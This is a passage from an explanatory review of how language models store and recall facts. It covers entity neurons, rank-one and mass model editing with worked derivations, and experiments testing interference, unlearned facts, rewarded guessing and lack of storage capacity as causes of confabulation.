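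They also tried to make the model recall facts about an entity without seeing its name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of all entities and activated the neuron for the missing entity. The first token of the right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 1.8 per cent when they activated another entity's neuron. They tested only questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, and for each entity they chose the activation strength that worked best, from a range that went up to 200 times the normal change in activity. The success rate is therefore optimistic, but it is still far higher than the rate with the wrong neurons.

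The results were much weaker in models from other developers:

| Model | Entities affected by suppressing their neuron (of 200) | Of these, entities recalled by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Many of the 200 entities, such as countries and cities, have one-word names, which avoid the Michael Duncan problem. Some of the neurons also seem to respond to only part of a name. In Qwen2.5-7B, Madrid and Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, and so do Troy and Helen of Troy. But Will Smith and Michael Jackson, whose names have very common parts, each have their own neuron that passed the suppression test. Most misspellings of Barack Obama led to the same neuron as the correct spelling, and Paris had the same neuron in several scripts, so these neurons appear to respond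 to more than one exact sequence of tokens.

A neuron of this kind could identify an entity without storing the facts about it. It would add a distinctive vector, which later layers would use as a key to look up the facts, much as in a hash table. Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as access points to knowledge that may be spread over many other parts of the model. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have about 114,000 neurons. If the model stores facts about more people, places and films than that, it could not have a separate neuron for each, though well-known entities may have their own.

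The results still conflict with those for Michael Jordan in Pythia, where no neuron seemed to matter for all nine facts. Differences between the models may explain the conflict, as the table suggests.

### Small circuits among many neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a few neurons can also be enough for a whole task. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs such as "is" and "are" to the subject of a sentence. They ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on the choice of verb, kept the top ones and fixed the others at their average activity. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and disabling those 200 removed it.

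Earlier work had found much larger circuits, partly because it measured the output of each MLP layer. That output mixes the contributions of all the layer's neurons, and circuits based on it were about 100 times larger than those based on individual neurons. Measuring layer outputs can therefore make storage look more diffuse than it is.

Verb agreement follows a rule, however, so it has the kind of macrofeature that Google DeepMind expects to find in interpretable circuits. Naming the capital of the state that contains a given city is closer to factual recall. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that represent individual steps in this task, such as getting from the city to its state, and changed the model's answer by altering the neurons' activity. The same neurons may take part in many other lookups, so this result is compatible with facts sharing neurons.

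## What editing single facts reveals about storage

Researchers can also test a theory of storage by writing a new fact into a model's weights. If the second matrix of an MLP layer works as a linear memory, a small calculated change to it should give one subject a new answer without changing the answers for other subjects. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made such edits with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Single edits of this kind work well, but their success is weak evidence about where and how the model stored the original fact.

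### The smallest change that stores a new pair

An ungated MLP layer computes $B\,\sigma(Ax)$. ROME treats the output of the hidden neurons, $\sigma(Ax)$, as the key and the second matrix as the memory, written here as $W$ instead of $B$. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer already handles, and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME assumes that training has brought $WK$ as close to $V$ as possible in squared error, which means that

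$$W K K^\top = V K^\top .$$

The new matrix $\hat W$ must return the new value $v_*$ for the new key $k_*$ exactly, and subject to that, it should keep $\|\hat W K - V\|^2$ as small as possible. A vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers enforces the exact requirement. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat W K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top .$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second eliminates $V$. With $C = KK^\top$, the result is

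$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The change is a single outer product, like one stored pair in a Hebbian memory, except that $C^{-1}$ steers it away from directions that are common among the old keys. Because $V$ no longer appears in the formula, the method requires only $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, and not a list of the facts already in the layer.

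For a small example, suppose a memory links the Louvre, with key $(1,0)$, to Paris, with value $(1,0)$, and the Colosseum, with key $(0,1)$, to Rome, with value $(0,1)$. $W$ is then the identity matrix. If the Louvre comes up nine times as often as the Colosseum, $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. We now want to move the Eiffel Tower, with key $(1,1)$, to Rome, using the value $(0,2)$. The old matrix returns $(1,1)$ for the tower, a tie between the two cities, so the output has to change by $r = (-1,1)$. The formula gives

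$$\hat W = W + r\,(0.1,\;0.9) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & -0.9\\ 0.1 & 1.9\end{pmatrix},$$

where $r$ is a column and $(0.1,\;0.9)$ a row. The tower is now in Rome. The output for the Louvre shifts by only $0.1r$, to $(0.9, 0.1)$, which is still Paris, and the Colosseum stays in Rome. If we had ignored $C$ and used the plain outer product, both old outputs would have shifted by $0.5r$, and the Louvre would have ended in a tie.

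The formula limits changes to the outputs for common keys by allowing larger changes for rare ones. If we had instead given the tower the value $(2,0)$, which places it firmly in Paris, the output for the Colosseum would have become $(0.9, 0.1)$, moving the Colosseum to Paris too.

### From tracing to thousands of edits

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit using a method they called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each of 1,000 facts that it could complete correctly. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run.

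Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers at that token recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring only one MLP layer's output had almost no effect, which suggests that the information builds up over several layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject when processing its last token, and conjectured that any of these layers could store a given fact.

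ROME tests this on one layer. It takes the key from the subject's last token, averaged over several random passages placed before the subject. It then uses gradient descent to find a value that makes the model give the new answer while hardly changing how it continues a phrase such as "The Space Needle is a". The key identifies only the subject, so the value has to encode both the relation and the answer.

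The main test used false statements, such as one that puts the Space Needle in Paris. After every edit to GPT-2 XL, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so for 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning also inserted every false answer, but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4 per cent. Each edit works in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris needs a second edit to name it as a Paris landmark.

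Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to many facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, replaces the exact requirement with a compromise between old and new facts:

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, and the columns of $R$ are the changes needed in their outputs. $C_0$ is $C$ multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the method protects old facts. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model).

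After 10,000 simultaneous edits with real facts, GPT-J ranked the right answer first for 96.7 per cent of the edited questions and 89.7 per cent of reworded ones. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only slightly, from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row instead left accuracy at 21.0 per cent on the edited questions and 0.9 per cent on unrelated ones.

Although 10,000 is a large number of edits, they use little of the layers' capacity. At 15.6 bits per fact, they take about 156,000 bits, while the six edited matrices have roughly 400 million weights. Each matrix reads from 16,384 neurons, so it could return exact values for 10,000 independent keys without any superposition among them. The experiment therefore reveals little about how many facts such a layer can hold.

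### What a successful edit proves

The formula for $\hat W$ works for any matrix and almost any key, whether or not the matrix has ever stored a fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) starts from this observation and applies ROME to several different matrices in Mamba, a recurrent language model. A successful edit shows that a layer's output at a certain token can change the answer, but not that the original answer came from there.

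Success on rephrased prompts is also weaker evidence than it seems. The rephrasings keep the subject's name, and in these models a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Words after the name cannot change the key, so every version of the question produces nearly the same key. Results for similar subjects are more informative, because the algebra does not guarantee that their keys will differ enough.

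*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing with editing for 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. Edits were not more successful in the layers where tracing located a fact, as would be expected if editing worked by replacing a stored fact. Tracing located many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet edits in the usual layers changed those facts too. The correlation between tracing effects and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, the standard choice for ROME, and close to zero in most other layers.

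The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. ROME achieved at least 96 per cent of the possible improvement in every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other measures of success, including rephrased prompts and similar subjects. Tracing did not help much with erasing facts either.

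Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. In the edited layer, the new output replaces the old one for that key. The other layers still add their outputs to the running vector, but gradient descent only has to find a value strong enough to outweigh them. The old fact may therefore still be in the model after the edit. They left this hypothesis to later work.

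An inserted fact can also look different from one learned in training. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of ROME's change to identify the edited layer.

Disabling parts of a model is a better test of where its own facts come from than editing it, because disabling adds nothing new. Teaching notes by Kowshik and Feucht (2024), *Factual Association*, describe an experiment in which Geva and colleagues switched off parts of ten layers at a time. Switching off the MLP parts removed about 88 per cent of the attributes that could otherwise be read from the subject's vector, while switching off attention removed less than 30 per cent. This supports a large role for MLP layers, but it does not show that each fact is stored in a single layer or that the layer's second matrix stores it linearly.

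### Overlap between keys in pretrained models

A linear memory works well only if its keys overlap little. Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli (2025) measured the angles between the inputs to the second MLP matrix in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama 2 7B in *How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?* The keys for randomly chosen tokens were relatively close to orthogonal, but the keys for the subjects of facts were significantly less orthogonal. Crosstalk should therefore be worst for the subject keys, which are the ones that editing methods use. Small overlaps are compatible with linear storage but don't prove it, because they would also help many other kinds of computation.

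Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out how such overlaps affect repeated editing. Suppose someone makes $n$ ROME edits, where edit $i$ has key $k_i$ and changes that key's output by $\delta_i$. The output for any other key $k$ then shifts by

$$\sum_{i=1}^n p(k_i,k)\,\delta_i, \qquad p(k_i,k) = \frac{k_i^\top C^{-1}k}{k_i^\top C^{-1}k_i}.$$

In the Eiffel Tower example, $p$ is 0.1 for the Louvre and 0.9 for the Colosseum. If $p$ is zero for every pair of keys, any number of edits leaves the other facts intact.

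Hu and colleagues calculated $p$ between 128 subjects in 11 models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 2 13B. In every layer of every model, most values were close to zero but some were much larger. Within a model family, the values were generally more concentrated around zero in larger models, which Hu and colleagues attribute to those models' greater storage capacity. The extra dimensions alone could explain part of this concentration, since random overlaps shrink as $1/\sqrt d$.

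In the first layer of GPT-J, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky have a $p$ of 1.00, so an edit there that changes one man's native language to French also changes the other's. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning, but they also found a $p$ of 1.00 for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1.

Shared tokens are a simpler explanation for these overlaps. Both surnames probably end in the same token, as do both version numbers, and ROME takes its key from the last token. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so its first MLP layer receives only that token's embedding and cannot distinguish names that end in the same token. This fits the evidence from Pythia that a model needs several layers to combine the tokens of a name. Large overlaps in the first layer therefore need not reflect a shortage of space for facts.

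### Long runs of edits

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), models that were edited repeatedly first lost facts gradually and then collapsed. On GPT-J, the gradual phase lasted much longer with MEMIT than with ROME. The sum of small shifts derived by Hu and colleagues readily explains the gradual losses, but it is less clear why one more edit can disable a model.

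Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent the interference by allowing changes only in directions that the old keys do not use. They multiply each change $\Delta$ by a projection matrix $P$, chosen so that $\Delta P k = 0$ for every protected key $k$. In the two-dimensional example, protecting only the Louvre leaves the direction $(0,1)$ free. The edit can then move the tower to Rome without affecting the Louvre, but it shifts the Colosseum's output by the full $r$. Protecting both old keys leaves no free direction, which makes the edit impossible.

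A pretrained layer comes close to this second case. Fang and colleagues took keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, which is several times the number of neurons in the layer, so strictly unused directions are rare. They count a direction as free if the corresponding eigenvalue of the matrix of old keys, $K_0K_0^\top$, is at most 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate in practice, although the theorem behind it is exact.

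The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 sequential edits. The first two columns of figures show how often the model prefers the new answer, and the last shows how often it still prefers the true answer for similar subjects.

| Method | Edited prompts | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 8% | 11% | 89% |
| ROME | 64% | 61% | 49% |
| MEMIT | 66% | 65% | 52% |
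| AlphaEdit | 99% | 94% | 68% |

Each test compares two answers, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would score about 50 per cent in every column. ROME and MEMIT score only a little above that. AlphaEdit clearly inserts the new facts, but its score for similar subjects drops from 89 to 68 per cent, so the projection leaves many old facts unprotected.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these results and continued to 10,000 edits. After 5,000 edits, all four models they tested scored between 48 and 49 per cent on the edited prompts, which is chance level. They suggest that the edits may have used up the free directions. But the models' hidden layers range from 6,400 to 16,384 neurons, so it would be odd for them all to run out of free directions after about the same number of edits.

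After 10,000 edits, GPT-J had recovered to 98 per cent and Llama 3 8B to 69 per cent, while the other two models stayed at chance. Suresh and Hariharan could not rule out that GPT-J's recovery was an artefact of the evaluation, and the same doubt applies to the earlier collapse. General tests give firmer evidence of damage. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the same edits.

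AlphaEdit also depends on details of a model's design. After 2,000 edits, it scored 99.8 per cent on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45 per cent on Gemma 2 2B. Gemma rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the running vector, so later layers probably don't receive the change that the formula calculated. The models on which AlphaEdit scored well often wrote incoherent text after editing, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

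### Replacing the whole layer

Garcia and colleagues tested editing in the one-layer transformer, where they knew that the MLP layer stores who wrote each of 16,384 books. To change some of these facts, they trained a new MLP layer on the complete revised list and replaced the old one with it, without adjusting the rest of the transformer.

They compared this with adapted and tuned versions of the earlier editors. The table shows accuracy after they changed a tenth of the facts.

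| Method | Changed facts | Unchanged facts | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 83.4% | 0.1% | 0.003 |
| MEMIT | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.005 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.2% | 76.6% | 0.550 |
| New MLP layer | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.999 |

The overall score, which also covers rephrased questions, is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any part is low. ROME inserted most of the new authors but destroyed nearly all the old ones, while MEMIT preserved the old authors but inserted almost no new ones. The paper's introduction says that earlier methods fall to about 30 per cent, which does not match these detailed results.

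A shortage of space can explain why editing failed here even though the edited layer held the facts. The layer has 512 neurons and about 393,000 weights. Each author takes 14 bits, so the layer stores about 0.58 bits per parameter, more than a thousand times the load that MEMIT's 10,000 edits added to GPT-J. Editing had to insert 1,638 new facts and preserve 14,746 old ones. Retraining can change all three matrices, but the earlier editors change only the last one, which can return exact values for at most 512 independent keys.

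A second experiment fits this explanation. The best of the earlier editors scored 0.847 on a constructed layer of 1,024 neurons, though Garcia and colleagues had also set this layer's weights differently.

The replacement relies on each book title being a single token and on the modified transformer design that Garcia and colleagues also used in their capacity tests. It also requires a complete list of the facts in the layer, which nobody has for a pretrained language model.

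## Why models invent facts about rare subjects

Language models sometimes give fluent, specific but false answers, as if from memory. These confabulations, also called hallucinations, are most common for subjects that rarely appear in the training data. Interference between stored facts can cause such errors, and a 2026 experiment strongly suggests that it does during fine-tuning. For rare facts from pretraining, most of the evidence can also be explained without interference.

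### A weak signal among strong ones

In the interference account, the model has stored the fact, but only weakly. Suppose a linear memory holds the birthplaces of two chemists. Marie Curie appears often in training, so the outer product linking her to Warsaw has weight 1. A little-known chemist from Lyon appears rarely, and that pair has weight 0.1. If the two keys have an inner product of 0.3 and the vectors for the cities are orthogonal, a query about the little-known chemist gives Lyon a score of 0.1 and Warsaw a score of 0.3, so the memory returns Warsaw. If the inner product were 0.05, Warsaw would score only 0.05 and the memory would correctly return Lyon.

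The wrong answer is plausible because similar questions have similar keys. A key includes the relation "born in" as well as the name, so most of the crosstalk comes from other people's birthplaces, and the model usually answers with a city. Even when no famous person has a similar key, many small overlaps can add up to more than the signal, and the city would then look arbitrary.

This explanation also assumes that rare facts remain weakly stored. In theory, further training evens out the margins if the memory has room for every fact. Interference should therefore matter most when the memory is nearly full, or when training stops before the margins of rare facts reach those of common ones.

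### Other explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that the model never learned the fact. It may still have learned what kind of answer fits, as in the training stage where a model predicts the answer from the relation alone.

The strongest models seem to make more errors from failed recall than from missing knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models had encoded nearly all the facts it tested, but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of them without reasoning. With reasoning, they failed on 11 to 12 per cent. Failed recall accounted for more than 70 per cent of GPT-5.2's errors. Recall was worse for less popular facts, as interference predicts, but it also depended on the direction of the question, which may be unrelated to interference. The most obscure facts may be missing altogether, since in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reasoning helped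 most with moderately obscure facts and not at all with the most obscure ones.

A second rival explanation is that training rewards guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under these rules, even a guess with a one in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know", so a model that developers tune for high scores will learn to guess.

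Kalai and colleagues also prove that pretraining produces errors before any such tuning. They use the model as a classifier that accepts a statement if its probability is above a certain threshold, and test it on an equal mixture of true statements and random errors. Then

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2\times(\text{classification error}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta ,$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. They argue that $\delta$ is small after pretraining. A birthday that never occurred in the training data looks no different from the 364 wrong dates, so the classifier makes many mistakes and the model must too. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The number of facts seen once matters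 because it indicates how many remain unseen. The proof makes no assumption about the network's design, so it would also hold for a memory without crosstalk.

A third possible cause is that the model mistakes an unfamiliar name for a familiar one. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in a model's internal vectors that indicate whether an entity, such as an athlete or a film, is familiar to the model. Changing the activity along these directions changed whether a chat model refused to answer. The directions also disrupted attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the question. If they wrongly mark a name as familiar, the model may answer without having any facts to retrieve.

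Rewarded guessing and a failed name check explain why a model answers instead of declining, and interference explains why a wrong answer outscores the right one. All three could contribute to the same confabulation. Interference could also make the name check fail, since a detector that only adds up evidence from each token might classify Michael Duncan as a known athlete.

### Recall by model size and topic

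*Predictable Confabulations* tested how recall depends on model size and on how much has been written about a topic. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. These ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service compared the 8,913 resulting references with public databases. When checked against 301 human ratings, the service missed some real papers but never accepted a fabricated one.

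Each reference received a score from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the average scores roughly followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19 .$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of published works on the topic. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a quality of 0.58 on climate change and 0.15 on rural school dropout. Having ten times as many works on a topic raises the predicted quality about as much as doubling the number of parameters. The curve explains 60 per cent of the variance, with 42 points due to model size and 18 to the topic.

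The researchers arrived at this form by thinking about interference. They assume that a fact's signal grows as a power of its frequency and that the noise shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of dimensions available for facts. They also assume that $N$ grows as a power of model size. The logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio is then a sum of two logarithms, as in $z$. They stress that this reasoning motivates the sigmoid but does not derive it, and that other explanations could also fit the data. The curve depends only on combinations of the assumed exponents, so the data cannot test each assumption separately.

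Larger models recalled more obscure papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Crosstalk between stored facts would produce this pattern, but so would a memory without crosstalk that stored the most common facts first, because a larger memory would have room for rarer ones.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates the size of closed models from how well they answer questions about obscure facts. Its test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, such as when a minor museum was founded or what a little-cited computer scientist works on. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size ($R^2 = 0.91$). Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size.

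The resulting estimates are rough. The paper puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 15 trillion. Refusals make a model look smaller than it is. The estimate for Claude Opus drops from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which the paper attributes to more frequent refusals. Whether a model answers questions about rare subjects therefore depends on both what it has stored and its later training.

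In the same data, models recognised researchers with common East Asian names 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for distinctive names, after taking citations into account. Interference between overlapping keys would explain this gap, but so would ambiguity in the training text about which person a name refers to. Fame also helps more with some facts about a subject than with others. For the best-known places and institutions, models correctly answered 73 per cent of questions about names but only 47 per cent of questions about founding years. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30 and 26 per cent. The strength of a memory thus seems to depend on how often the particular fact appears, not just how often its subject does.

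### Common facts that displace rare ones

If interference causes confabulations, many wrong answers should belong to better-known subjects with similar keys. Individual examples fit this prediction. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) describes a prompt about the little-known Elon Ganor that drew a model's internal state towards Elon Musk. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". The model named Kaplan, who wrote a more famous paper on scaling laws. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) had already used the term "overshadowing" for such errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a test around confusions between similar scientists.

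Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect in a controlled experiment. They trained models on two types of artificial statements, which shared most of their tokens but required different answers. The common type outnumbered the rare one by ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. They counted how often a model gave the common answer to a rare question, relative to how often it recalled the common facts correctly. This rate rose with the logarithm of the frequency ratio. It also rose when the shared tokens made up more of the question, which is consistent with interference because the keys then overlap more.

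However, the rate was higher in larger models, whereas crosstalk should shrink as a network gains dimensions. Lack of storage cannot explain the result either, because the training data had at most about 20 million tokens, or roughly 300 million bits, and a model with 2.8 billion parameters can store several billion bits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise more strongly from the common statements and so ignore the token that makes a rare one different.

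This is consistent with the finding that larger models recall more references, because the experiment counts only errors in which the common answer replaces the rare one. A small model can also fail in other ways, such as by giving an unrelated answer.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that when two models from different companies were both wrong about a rare fact, they gave the same wrong answer only about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 30 to 55 per cent for models that share weights. If famous neighbours caused most confabulations, different models should often make the same mistakes, since they learn from much the same text. However, many of the questions ask for a year or a specific work, so exact matches are unlikely in any case. The result is also compatible with crosstalk from many small overlaps, which would differ from model to model.

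The weakest models in *Predictable Confabulations* seem to fill gaps with generic material. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Eight of Llama 3.2 1B's nine references for political science were the same book with different years. These errors look more like guesses from a template than confusion with a similar fact.

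### Errors that a full memory must make

Two papers from 2026 derive confabulation from a lack of storage space. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a memory that must give true claims high scores and false claims low ones. Plausible false claims vastly outnumber true ones, and no rule separates the two.

They prove that if the usual logarithmic loss measures the errors, the best memory of limited size gives every true claim the same high score. It gives exactly that score to a fraction $q$ of the false claims too, and zero to the rest. The space it needs is

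$$\log_2\frac1q \ \text{ bits per fact.}$$

The memory behaves as if it kept only a short fingerprint of each fact and accepted any claim with a matching fingerprint. With 10 bits per fact, it accepts one false claim in 1,024. If there are a million false claims for every true one, it accepts nearly 1,000 false claims per fact. With 20 bits, that number falls to about one.

A stricter threshold cannot remove these errors, because the accepted false claims have the same score as the true ones. Guo and Li show that any method of accepting or rejecting claims involves a tradeoff between false acceptances, forgotten facts and storage space.

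Researchers tested the theory on small transformers trained to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. As predicted, some unfamiliar strings scored as high as the real ones. The models stored about 12 per cent more information than the minimum needed for their error rates. When the training loss put more weight on recognising the real strings, the models also accepted more false ones. In tests on random identification numbers and real book numbers, a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B stored 14 to 22 per cent more than the minimum.

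Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, study answers to questions instead of judgements about claims. There are $N$ possible questions, each with one of $K$ random answers. The learner sees $M$ of the answers and stores them in $B$ bits. Its error rate over all questions is then at least

$$\frac MN\,\delta^*\!\left(\frac BM\right) + \left(1-\frac MN\right)\left(1-\frac1K\right).$$

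The second term comes from questions whose answers the learner never saw. The first comes from answers it saw but stored imperfectly. The function $\delta^*(r)$ is the lowest possible error rate with $r$ bits per fact, and the equation

$$r = \log_2 K - h(\delta^*) - \delta^*\log_2(K-1)$$

determines it for $r$ up to $\log_2 K$, where $h(x) = -x\log_2x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$.

If each fact has ten possible answers, storing it perfectly takes 3.32 bits. A memory of 160 bits can store 50 such facts with an error rate of about 1 per cent, but if it has to store 500, the error rate rises to at least 65 per cent. Storing 48 facts exactly and guessing the rest would get about 81 per cent of the 500 wrong. Spreading the memory over all the facts gives more right answers, but leaves none of the facts fully reliable.

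To look for this pattern in language models, Wang and colleagues taught them invented facts using LoRA adapters of different sizes. The models made more errors on the taught facts as the number of facts grew, but larger adapters could hold more facts before errors rose. With reworded questions, errors rose at a smaller number of facts than with direct ones. On facts the models had never seen, the error rate stayed near 90 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Adapter size is only a rough substitute for a number of bits, so the experiment tests the general pattern and not the exact formula.

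Neither theorem depends on crosstalk. Crosstalk may cause these errors in a neural network, but a memory that kept every fact in its own slot would also make them if the slots were too small. Adding facts both leaves less space for each one and increases crosstalk, so the adapter experiment cannot show which causes the errors. Both theorems also treat all facts as equally common, so they can explain why models make the most errors on rare facts only if the memory gives those facts less space.

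### Changing the overlap between keys

The explanations differ most clearly in which facts they expect to fail and what should replace them.

| Explanation | Facts most at risk | Likely wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | weakly stored ones with keys close to those of common facts | answers that belong to similar keys |
| Fact never learned | those with few or no exposures | typical answers for the relation |
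| Rewarded guessing | any that the model is unsure of | whatever seems most probable |
| Failed name check | those about unknown names that seem familiar | not specified |
| Lack of space | all of them, once the memory is full | no special link to similar keys |

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They studied facts that a model knows before fine-tuning and gets wrong afterwards. When they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 new facts, its accuracy on other, well-known facts fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 78 per cent. Fine-tuning only on facts that the model already knew caused no such loss.

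The researchers then taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the invented ones had name-like labels, but by no more than 4 points when they had random identifiers. A simple shortage of space or a learned habit of guessing should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both cases.

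In a finer test with 10,000 places, Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two tokens in the realistic place names with pieces of random identifiers. They measured the overlap with real cities before fine-tuning.

| Invented names | Average cosine with real cities | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
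| Pieces of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

A linear memory would behave this way. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises Greece's score on a question about Milan in proportion to the overlap of the two keys. Many such changes can outweigh Italy's lead over other countries as the answer for Milan. The size of their random part depends on the number of new facts multiplied by the average squared overlap.

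The measured cosines do not fit this formula in detail. They imply that a million random identifiers have at least 20 times as much total squared overlap with real cities as 10,000 name-like places, yet the identifiers caused less forgetting. Part of the measured overlap is probably common to all place names and harmless. Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as qualitative and use it only to predict which kinds of names cause more forgetting.

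Two other results support interference as the explanation. In the experiment with 8,000 facts, the model was also trained to keep its output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy. It then learned almost as many new facts, but accuracy on the old ones ended at 91 per cent instead of 78, so the model had enough capacity for both. Ordinary fine-tuning also lowered accuracy by about 21 points on facts the model had previously got right only some of the time, compared with 13 points on well-known facts, as the theory predicts for facts with small margins.

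This is good evidence that overlapping keys can turn right answers into wrong ones. But the experiment adds new facts to a finished model in a short burst, whereas pretraining mixes rare and common facts from the start. It also measures which facts the model loses, but doesn't show how often the wrong answer comes from the most similar new key. *Predictable Confabulations* calls for pretraining experiments that vary the frequency of facts independently of model size. To test interference, these experiments would also have to vary the overlap between keys and record which wrong answers the models give.
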